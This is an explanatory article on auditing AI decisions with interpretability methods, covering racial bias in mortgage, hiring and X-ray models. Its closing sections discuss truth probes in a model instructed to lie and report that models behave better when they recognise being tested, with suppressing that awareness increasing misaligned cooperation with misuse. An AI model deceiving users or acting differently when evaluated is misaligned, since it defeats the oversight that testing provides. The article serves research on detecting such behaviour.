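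The researchers also failed to find race with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are usually easier to interpret. The features that differed most between the groups had no evident connection to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to isolate it. The vector may instead combine many associations with individual names.

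### A more informative steering test

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how to run a steering experiment with better controls. The researchers altered activations in Gemma 3 to find where it computes the confidence it reports in its answers. They measured how much the activations at a given token vary naturally over 3,000 trials. After their interventions, the cosine similarity with the original activations stayed above 0.99, within the usual range. Adding a perpendicular vector 40% as long as the original activation would reduce it to about 0.93. As a control, they also intervened on the next token. This moved the activations about as far from normal but changed the model's stated confidence much less, so general disruption could not explain the main result.

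An auditor of the mortgage model could similarly steer at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 and record the change in the score for "A" relative to "B". This would reveal effects too small to reverse any decisions.

Even strength 1 isn't completely safe, because the average difference between two groups may not match the difference for any particular input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example with a small network that classifies inputs as A or B. Adding the average difference to one of the class B inputs changes the answer to A, but only by switching on a dormant pathway. Patching in the activations from the matched application avoids this problem, provided the auditor replaces the whole layer at every token.

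A model's use of race is easier to show if its outputs already differ by race. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied a small Gemma model that admitted 26% more White than Black applicants to a hypothetical university when only names indicated race. They used DAS to find a subspace for race, then replaced each applicant's position in it with the average over all races. This cut the bias by 37 to 57%. The intervention removed part of a real disparity without exaggerating the representation of race, which makes it much better evidence of use. However, the subspace did not transfer well to other prompt formats.

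Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also found disparities when they gave several open models loan prompts that stated the applicant's race. At low credit scores, for example, Mistral 7B generally offered Black applicants higher interest rates than White applicants with the same score. Steering against the influence of race reduced the disparities by 33% on average and by up to 70%. These models are older than Gemma-3, and the prompts contained little besides race and credit score, so the results don't conflict with the equal approval rates in Tripathy and Buckmann's study. But they do show that equal treatment by one model on one form may not extend to other models or prompts.

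### Dormant information as a risk

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and safety rules, suppresses the influence of race on decisions without removing the information about race. Their main concern is that a new prompt, further training or a change to the model's design might later restore that influence. In their experiments, changing the instructions or retraining a tiny part of the model could create large racial gaps in approvals. They therefore want auditors to test a model's internals as well as its outputs.

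An older experiment shows that a model can start using retained information again. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. The model was better at recognising women's occupations when more women worked in them, with a correlation of 0.76 between this advantage and the share of women. Training on data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation reduced the correlation to 0.32, but gender was still almost as easy to extract from the activations. When the researchers retrained only the final classification layer, the correlation rose to 0.70. The rest of the network had not changed, so the new layer must have relied on information that was already there.

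The other task was to work out which person a pronoun referred to. Training on extra sentences with the genders swapped made gender harder to extract and reduced the bias from 6.63 to 2.30. After retraining, the bias rose only to 3.67. In these two cases, less of the bias returned when the model had retained less information about gender.

Removing the information does not guarantee that a model stays fair. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) found that bias increased when models were trained on new tasks, whether or not they had already been debiased. It attributed the increase to the new training data, but cited earlier work that reached the opposite conclusion. In the mortgage case the name is on the form, so further training could teach almost any capable model to penalise it. A useful comparison would be to train the same model to penalise an arbitrary set of names from both groups. If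 that were just as easy, the retraining result would show how easily the model can be altered, but not that it contains a suppressed racial bias.

The risk is still a good reason to repeat an audit after every change to the model or its prompt. But it isn't evidence that the current model discriminates, and an auditor should report the two findings separately.

### The 22 decisions that changed

The equal approval rates also leave some uncertainty about the current model. The gap in favour of White-associated names was (12 − 10) / 1,500, or 0.13 percentage points. Its standard error is approximately √22 / 1,500, or 0.31 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.75 points. At the upper end, 100,000 applicants with Black-associated names would receive 750 fewer approvals than the same applicants with White-associated names.

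The true uncertainty is probably larger than this interval, which reflects the limited number of applications but not the limited number of names. The study used only 15 names for each group, so each name appeared on about 100 applications. The results could also differ for a real lender, especially if more of its applicants were close to the approval threshold.

An average gap near zero can also hide effects on individuals. Cook and Kazinnik point out that if a model always gives the same output for the same input, a researcher can attribute any change in the output to the change in the input. Tripathy and Buckmann's model always chose the higher-scoring answer, so the name changed the decision in each of the 22 pairs, even though the effects nearly cancelled out overall.

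This doesn't show that race was the reason. A language model's scores can shift slightly with any change in wording, so any new name might change the decision on a borderline application. To separate the effect of race from this noise, an auditor could swap each name in the same 1,500 applications for another from the same group. If about 22 decisions changed again, there would be no sign that the racial association of the names mattered. If only two or three changed, most of the original 22 changes would probably be due to race or something else that distinguishes the two groups of names. The model would then be using that information in individual decisions, helping some applicants and harming others, despite its nearly equal approval rates.

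## Testing the decisions themselves: hiring and medical images

An auditor can also test only the decisions, without using the activations. The usual method comes from experiments on human employers, in which researchers answer job advertisements with fictitious resumes that differ only in the applicant's name, then count the replies. The mortgage study did the same with a model, swapping names on 1,500 applications. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works on commercial models.

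### How a matched-pair audit works

1. Collect applications like the ones the model will receive.
2. Make two copies of each. Put a cue to group 0 in one copy and a cue to group 1 in the other.
3. Run both copies with the same prompt and settings.
4. Count the discordant pairs, in which the two decisions differ, and note which copy succeeded in each.

Let *n* be the number of pairs, *d*₀ the number in which only the group-0 copy succeeds, and *d*₁ the number in which only the group-1 copy succeeds. The gap in success rates is (*d*₀ − *d*₁) / *n*, and its standard error is approximately

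√(*d*₀ + *d*₁ − (*d*₀ − *d*₁)² / *n*) / *n*

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of resumes, the model accepts only the group-0 copy in 40 pairs and only the group-1 copy in 20. The gap is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.77, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the auditor had instead compared 1,000 resumes from group 0 with 1,000 unrelated ones from group 1, and the model accepted about half of them, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points, and a 2-point gap could not be distinguished from chance. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because the two copies have the same qualifications.

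The gap alone doesn't show how many decisions the swap changed. If the counts were 160 and 140, the gap would still be 2 points, but the standard error would rise to 1.7 points. The audit would then give little evidence of an average difference, even though the swap had changed 300 decisions. An auditor should therefore report both counts and compare them with the number of decisions that change when one name replaces another from the same group.

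A matched pair measures the total effect of the cue through all routes in the model. It cannot detect the effect of anything that stays the same in both copies. Suppose a model's score is 2*q* − *p*, where *p* is 1 if the resume lists a language spoken mainly in group 1. Swapping the name leaves *p* unchanged, so both copies in every pair get the same decision. The model would still reject many real applicants from group 1 because of the language they listed.

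### How the prompt changes the result

Early audits of language models found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most differences between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held when the prompt was more like one an employer would write. They used 111 real resumes for information technology jobs, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over the four.

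With a simple prompt, four open models showed racial gaps of less than about 2 points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta's page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds made little difference.

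The gaps were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to give their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also limited acceptances to candidates in the top 10%. In one condition, changing the demographic cue reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 resumes, and its written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

The selectivity instruction may matter partly because it moves the cut-off. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the score of everyone in group 1. The bonus changes a decision only if the applicant would otherwise have missed the cut-off by less than 0.1. If a prompt led the model to accept or reject nearly everyone, the decisions would barely show the bonus. Claude 4 Sonnet did reject nearly everyone under the top-10% instruction, so Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition. The cut-off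 is a less obvious explanation for the effect of the company details.

If an audit finds equal outcomes with one prompt, that is weak evidence that outcomes will be equal with another. The mortgage model's nearly equal approval rates came from a short form with six pieces of information, which is more like this study's simple prompts than its realistic ones.

### What a name stands for

The effect of a name is not the same as the effect of race. A name also hints at things other than race, such as class, and its effect may be larger if the model reacts to them. But it leaves out most of the ways race shapes a real resume, such as where someone studied, worked and volunteered, so its effect may be smaller if the model relies on those cues.

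Karvonen and Marks also tested a different cue, replacing the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College are historically Black institutions, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly White students. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also indicates prestige, region and academic focus, so this gap could have causes other than race.

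One way to avoid the ambiguity is to state the attribute outright. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) generated candidate profiles from public labour-market data for 177 occupations. Each profile listed measurable qualifications and the candidate's race, gender and disability status. They then used regression to estimate how much weight 29 models gave to each item.

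Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The advantage for women was about as large as that of an extra year of education. In the earlier experiments on human employers that the paper uses for comparison, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, and disabled applicants received 41% fewer than others.

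The averages also hide variation between candidates. The models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills, but penalised them more for lacking work experience. These groups could therefore have smaller advantages, or larger penalties, in a pool with many inexperienced applicants than in a pool of experienced ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute most of these effects to post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. They compared ten models before and after it. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disability penalty grew about two and a half times. But before post-training the models barely responded to qualifications either, so part of what the paper calls amplification is a stronger response to the profile as a whole. The weights on qualifications grew by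 a factor of roughly 3.4 to 4.5, which means the disability penalty shrank relative to qualifications.

Stating an applicant's race makes the cue clear but the application less realistic, since few resumes include it. A model may take the statement as a sign that someone is testing it or wants it to consider diversity. The results show that these models use a stated attribute, but they don't show how the models respond to one they have to infer.

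### Cues that survive anonymisation

Many employers delete names before screening. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested the cues to ethnicity and gender that remain. They wrote 100 resumes for real job advertisements in Singapore, then added a short section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. For example, a Malay candidate might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, while a male candidate might build computers. The 4,000 versions covered four ethnic groups and two genders, and work experience and qualifications stayed the same across versions of each resume.

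When asked, the models could infer ethnicity and gender from these sections almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash relied mainly on languages to infer ethnicity. Without them, its score fell from 0.97 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It needed activities, volunteering and hobbies to infer gender.

The researchers then had 18 models choose between each version and the original resume, which lacked the extra section. On average, the success rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 points. Versions for Chinese men usually did best, and those for Indian candidates did worst. When models scored resumes one at a time, Malay women ranked last. Asking models for a short explanation did not reliably reduce the gaps, which rose slightly on average.

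These gaps could be legitimate if some of the added details are relevant to the job. For instance, a robotics club might suggest technical ability. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. Four models also favoured the Chinese version when only the stated language differed, although no advertisement required a language. That weakens the objection, but Mandarin could still be useful with customers in Singapore.

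The experiment also does not show how the cues affect the decision. A model that can infer ethnicity when asked may not do so while scoring a resume. It might instead give more credit for chess than for traditional dance. Either process would disadvantage the same applicants, but only inferring ethnicity involves a representation of it. Patching or removing that representation while the model scores the resume would help distinguish the two.

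### Combining name swaps with removal

Removal is easier to interpret when a name swap has already revealed a gap, because the auditor can check whether removal closes it. Karvonen and Marks estimated directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial scenarios, then moved the activations at every layer and token to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. The gaps in the four open models fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point.

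The models still worked after the edit. On a broad test of knowledge, two of them lost less than half a point, while Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

This is some of the strongest evidence that a language model uses a demographic representation. The models' ordinary decisions differed between the groups, and removing the representation nearly eliminated the differences. The directions came from names in artificial scenarios, but removing them also reduced the gap between colleges, which supports the view that the colleges affected decisions partly through race. The directions could still include other things that names and colleges both suggest, such as social background.

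In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) gave 111 resumes with different names to Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, along with the role and a yes-or-no question. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller also measured how far the models' activations lay along a direction for expertise, derived from sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." These scores did differ between groups.

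When Fuentes and Mueller steered along the expertise direction, hiring rates changed. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 49.6% to 74.6% when steered one way and fell to 24.8% when steered the other. They conclude that tests of behaviour can underestimate the biases inside a model. But steering shows only that the expertise direction can affect hiring, and the natural differences between groups may be too small to affect decisions. The candidates Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so a higher score evidently did not mean a better chance of being hired.

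They also built a second vector specifically for hiring, and it changed hiring rates too. However, they chose the layer and token where it most increased "Yes" relative to "No", so this result adds little evidence about what the models normally use.

Finding no significant gap is only limited evidence of equal treatment. If the two decisions differed in 11 of 111 pairs, the standard error of the gap would be 3 percentage points, and a gap of 5 points could be due to chance. Llama-3-8B also hired 95.3% of candidates without steering, which left little room for hiring rates to differ between groups.

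In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether a model can stop stereotyping people and still recognise demographic cues. They had Gemma-2-9B match names and professions with races and genders, used sparse autoencoders to find the features that contributed most to its answers about names, and switched those features off. For gender, stereotyping of professions fell by 6.1% and accuracy on names rose by 0.8%. For race, stereotyping fell by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%.

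Recognition and stereotyping therefore seem to depend on partly separate features, so an auditor should not expect race to be impossible to decode from a fair model. But the choice of features mattered a great deal, as another set increased racial stereotyping by more than 95%. The study also tested word matching, which is very different from judging resumes, and counted any departure from an even split of professions between groups as bias.

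### Why the hiring studies disagree

| Study | Cue | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Names or colleges | Real resumes with company details | Gaps of up to 12 points, favouring Black and female candidates |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated race, gender and disability | Profiles from labour-market data | Selection rates 8% higher for Black candidates, 13% higher for women and 6% lower for disabled candidates |
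| Fuentes and Mueller | Names | Resumes with a short prompt | No significant gaps in hiring |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities and hobbies | Artificial resumes from Singapore | Chinese men usually ranked highest, Indian and Malay candidates lowest |

Much of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Fuentes and Mueller used a short prompt, much like the simple one with which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias. Their null result is expected given the earlier study, and it doesn't show that their models would stay unbiased with a realistic prompt.

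The studies also cover different groups. Models that favour Black Americans over White Americans may still favour Chinese candidates over Malay ones. Post-training may have taught them to avoid familiar kinds of American discrimination. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in one model's safety training data, where text that argued for equal treatment was 40% less common for disability than for race. This fits the results, but it doesn't prove that the training data caused them.

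The numbers are not directly comparable either, because Wang and colleagues report relative differences, while the other studies report differences in percentage points. Selecting one group 8% more often than another means a gap of 4 points if the other group's rate is 50%, but only 0.8 points if it is 10%.

### Why X-rays need a different test

A researcher can change the name on a resume, but an X-ray has no obvious part to edit to change the patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even at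 hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

The researchers could not determine what the networks were detecting. A classifier that used age, sex, disease and body build together to predict race reached only about 0.65. Networks could still identify race from images that filters had made unrecognisable to radiologists, and usually from any one-ninth of an image. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) later reported that a chest X-ray model identified demographic attributes better than three experienced radiologists did on 480 images. A doctor reviewing a model's diagnoses would therefore struggle to notice if the diagnoses depended on race.

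Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can recognise race in medical images. They also wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They based this on earlier reports that diagnostic models are not equally accurate across groups, and acknowledged that their own work had not established any new disparities. They did not show that the ability to recognise race causes the unequal accuracy.

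Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, challenged that inference. They took a network trained to detect disease, froze everything except its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. This is a probe, and its AUC was 0.78 for identifying Black patients. They then repeated the test with other networks:

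| Network under the probe | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had no X-rays in its training data, so it could not have learned to use race for diagnosis. Its general visual features were still enough for the probe to learn to predict race. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race. But a probe can miss information that a model uses, so its success is not necessary either.

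### Comparing errors between groups

Glocker and colleagues proposed examining each group's error rates alongside the model's internal representations. For a model that decides whether an X-ray shows "no finding", a false positive is a sick patient classified as healthy. Glocker and colleagues set the model's threshold so that 20% of sick patients overall were misclassified this way. In a dataset from a Boston hospital, the false positive rate was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients.

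Such a gap can arise even if the model doesn't use race. Suppose a model wrongly clears 10% of patients with severe disease and 40% of those with mild disease, whatever their race. If 80% of the sick patients in group 0 have severe disease, the group's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. If only 50% of the sick patients in group 1 have severe disease, that group's error rate is 25%. The 9-point gap comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of severe and mild cases.

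To allow for such differences, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and rates of disease. The false positive rates became 21% for Black patients and 20% for White patients, and a similar gap in a dataset from Stanford disappeared. But one disparity persisted in the Stanford data, where the model detected 72% of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

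Resampling can adjust only for characteristics the hospital has recorded. It helps explain why error rates differ between groups, but the original error rates still matter for patients. If a model wrongly clears 25% of sick Black patients, those patients miss treatment whether the reason is their race or a different mix of illnesses.

They also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together, but this did not improve its detection of disease, which suggests that race added little useful information. However, in statistical tests, the ordinary disease model's scores for fluid around the lungs were distributed differently for Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they warned that their methods could miss weak connections.

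### Whether stronger encoding means less equal errors

Another approach is to train many models and check whether those that encode an attribute more strongly also have error rates that differ more between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposed this as a test for shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but have no medical basis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), training 3,456 models on chest X-rays from the Boston hospital.

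They measured how well a probe could predict each attribute, and compared this with the difference in error rates between groups. For "no finding" they used false positives, and for specific diseases they used missed cases. The correlations were strong:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race together | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
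| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that medical models use demographic shortcuts, while noting that a model may encode an attribute without using it. Their evidence is better than a single probe result because all the models for a task were tested on the same patients, so the mix of cases alone cannot explain why some had larger gaps than others. But a training setting could separately affect how strongly a model encodes the attribute and how large its gap is. For instance, it might make a network retain more detail of every kind and also respond more to differences in disease severity.

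Training methods that discourage the use of demographic information reduced the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, fairness at the original hospital was negatively correlated with fairness elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals. An audit of error rates at one hospital may therefore provide little information about error rates at another.

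### Removing race from X-ray models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested the connection more directly, using 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. They used six image models, four trained on everyday images, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained linear classifiers on the activations to detect ten conditions. They then subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, trained new classifiers on what remained, and measured how much accuracy fell.

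| Attribute | AUC for decoding it | Loss in AUC for detecting disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to decode but mattered most for detecting disease. The strength of an attribute's association with the condition in the patients' records best predicted its importance. That association explained about half of the variation in the losses, and the strength of encoding explained less than one additional percentage point.

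Removing race also did not make the models' accuracy more equal across racial groups. The average difference in AUC between the best and worst of four groups was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 afterwards. Removing two heart conditions widened the difference to 0.079. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how often the conditions occur and what they look like in each group. Some of it is noise, because the best and worst of four estimates will differ even if the true values are equal. The groups' AUCs were close when averaged over models and conditions, ranging from 0.752 to 0.767.

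The results are strong evidence that these classifiers don't need the linear information about race, but weaker evidence about whether the original classifiers used it. The researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, so it could learn to rely on other features instead. The removal was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still identify race with an AUC of 0.91. With a stricter, nonlinear removal, the ranking of attributes was the same, with sex and race at the bottom, but both had a small effect.

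AUC can also fail to reveal a harmful use of race, because it measures how well a model ranks patients, whereas a hospital has to choose a threshold. If a model slightly lowered the scores of all Black patients, the overall ranking might barely change, but more of these patients would fall below the threshold and go undiagnosed. Kim and colleagues found larger gaps in error rates at a fixed threshold than in AUC, with the error-rate gaps reaching 0.14 to 0.17 for age and race.

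These differences in method may explain much of the apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues, who trained whole networks to detect disease and compared errors at a threshold. Training a whole network could teach it to rely on race in ways that a linear classifier on fixed features would not. Hospitals usually adapt an existing model to their own task, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold after such adaptation. A researcher could test this by removing race from an adapted model without retraining its classifier, then checking whether the gap in missed diagnoses shrinks more than when an arbitrary direction of similar size is removed.

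## Truth, deception and test awareness in language models

An auditor can apply the same tests to attributes of a claim or a situation. A language model's activations may indicate that a statement is false, that its answer is misleading or that someone is testing it, even if its output mentions none of this. Developers want to detect deception in the activations because a deceptive model's answers would not reveal it.

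### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They gave Gemma-2-9B statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, and instructed it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", for each one. At layer 20 the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98, although only about 40% of the model's answers were correct.

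The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find out which parts of the activations the probe relied on. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and *fᵢ* is how active that feature is on the current input. This autoencoder had 16,384 features, most of them inactive on any one input. The probe's score depends on *w*·*h*, so each feature contributes roughly *fᵢ* × (*w*·*dᵢ*), its activity times the probe's weight on its direction.

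Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of the probe's weight, *w*·*dᵢ*, and separately by the model's sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in a feature's activity would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although less than one would be expected by chance.

They then deleted groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Deleting features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

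A deletion could also change answers by damaging the model, so the researchers checked its coherence by measuring the share of outputs that were still either "True" or "False". The share stayed at 100%. This rules out gibberish, but a model that answered "False" to everything would also pass. The check on "A" and "B" in the mortgage study has the same limitation.

The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the difference either. Deleting the 16 features with the largest probe weights removed 13.9% of the length of the activations, compared with 5.7% for the 16 shared features, yet it flipped fewer answers. This is a better comparison than the one with random features, because most random features are inactive on a given statement and deleting them removes almost nothing.

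| 16 features deleted | Answers flipped (%) | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Largest probe weight | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Greatest effect on the output, by sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The researchers selected the group in the first row by activity as well as weight. A feature with a weight of 3 contributes nothing to the probe's score if it is inactive, while one with a weight of 0.5 and an activity of 8 contributes 4. They chose the group to reproduce the probe's score, without using the model's answers. Deleting this group flipped the most answers, so the features that do most to determine the probe's score also matter to the model, but the probe's weights alone are not enough to identify them.

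Projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it answers these questions, but the researchers compared the result with deleting random features, not with projecting out a random direction.

The gap between the shared and probe-only features is also smaller in some other tests. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and deleted them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%. The effect also depends on how many features are deleted. Deleting the 96 highest-ranked shared features flipped 31% of answers, but deleting all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. This resembles the toy model Cancelled, where deleting everything at once hides the effects of the parts.

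### Why the flips did not restore honesty

In a sample of 800 statements, interfering with a lying model's representation of truth by deleting 16 shared features lowered its accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%, rather than making it more honest. The deletion changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". These figures imply that about 74 of the 90 changed answers went from right to wrong and about 16 from wrong to right.

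Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry evidence that a statement is true, so deleting them pushes the model towards "False" whatever the facts are. When a model instructed to lie is given a true statement, "False" is the answer that follows the instructions. The deletion therefore made the model follow its deceptive instructions more often.

The deletion flipped 12% of the model's original "True" answers and only 4% of its "False" ones, so this push toward "False" remains after accounting for how often the model gave each answer. The counts of 86 and 4 exaggerate the push because the model originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, which left far more "True" answers to change.

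The result also shows why a truth direction is not a deception direction. To lie reliably, a model needs information about what is true and a reason to say the opposite, and deleting the information leaves the reason in place. Finding a representation of deception would require a different comparison, such as the same statements with honest and deceptive instructions, and even that might only find a representation of the instructions' wording. A model that lies when told to may also work differently from one that misleads people without being asked.

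### A probe that gave no control

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, a language model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They presented a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways. When a question presupposed the falsehood, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model made between one and four errors.

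Across all five versions, the model made 29 errors that the researchers could analyse. To see whether the correct name was still present internally, they used a Jacobian lens, which estimates from a layer's activations which words the model is inclined to produce. For 25 of the errors, the correct name was among the lens's top ten words in at least one layer from 19 to 29.

The lens also gives a direction for each word. For these 25 prompts, the researchers projected out the direction for the false name ("London" in the example) from the same layers and had the model answer again. Two people judged the answers without knowing which direction had been removed.

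| Direction removed | Answers changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 22 of 25 | 11 |
| Correct name | 12 of 25 | 0 |
| Random | 7 of 25 | 0 |
| Unrelated word | 3 of 25 | 0 |
| Linear probe for false premises | 3 of 25 | 0 |

The annotators judged only the answers for the false name and the random direction. For the correct name and the unrelated word, the researchers used an automatic check that looked for the correct name and tended to overcount corrections. Removing the false name also made three answers worse.

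The researchers trained the linear probe on 640 other prompts, in pairs that differed only in whether the name in the premise was correct. Its accuracy at layer 10 was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They conclude that the probe detects a real representation but has no connection to the mechanism that sustains the false answer.

The contrast is weak evidence that the model does not use information about whether a premise is true. The intervention removed that information in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was only about 0.61. If the model used it around layer 10, the removal came too late to affect its decisions, as with the bracket models.

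The two directions also represent different things. The false name's direction represents one word, so removing it makes the model less likely to produce that word and more likely to produce the correct name. The probe's direction represents whether the premise is false. Removing it takes away information the model could use to correct the user, so there is little reason to expect more corrections.

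A better test would use the 96 prompts on which the model did not accept the falsehood. If removing the probe's direction at layer 10 made the model accept those falsehoods, that would be evidence that it normally uses the information to correct them.

### When a decoded direction does steer the output

A probe's direction can sometimes control what a model writes. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next, such as a social event, which changes a relationship between characters. The researchers then added the probe's direction for social events to the activations of OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote new stories.

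Strength is a multiple of how much the activations normally vary along the direction. At strength 16, adding the direction raised the average share of social events by 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4 points. At strength 32, adding it raised the share by 26.1 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 32.7, but 7 of the 100 stories written with the direction added contained no events at all. A random direction lowered the share at both strengths, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increases.

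The same method failed on Gemma-4-31B, even though upcoming events were slightly easier to decode from its activations than from OLMo's. At higher strengths, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of social events, and many stories degenerated. Jung and colleagues note that the choice of layer or other details of the method could explain the difference between the two models.

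OLMo's results show that the direction can affect the story, but not that it normally does, since the intended changes both ways appeared only at strengths 16 and 32, far beyond the usual variation. There is better evidence that Gemma-2-9B uses its truth direction, because projecting it out changed answers without adding anything. In Minerva, projecting out the probe's direction had almost no effect. All three directions came from successful probes but differed in their effects, so a developer has to test each one separately.

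### Suppressing the representation of a test

Developers test their models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. If a model behaves better when its activations represent the situation as a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. A developer can check for this by suppressing that representation and seeing whether the model behaves worse.

In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations also appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. But Anthropic has so far seen "only modest behavioral effects" from this awareness.

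Anthropic also studied the question in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model whose abilities and risks it described in a public *System Card* (2026). According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suppressing directions associated with test awareness increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on those directions.

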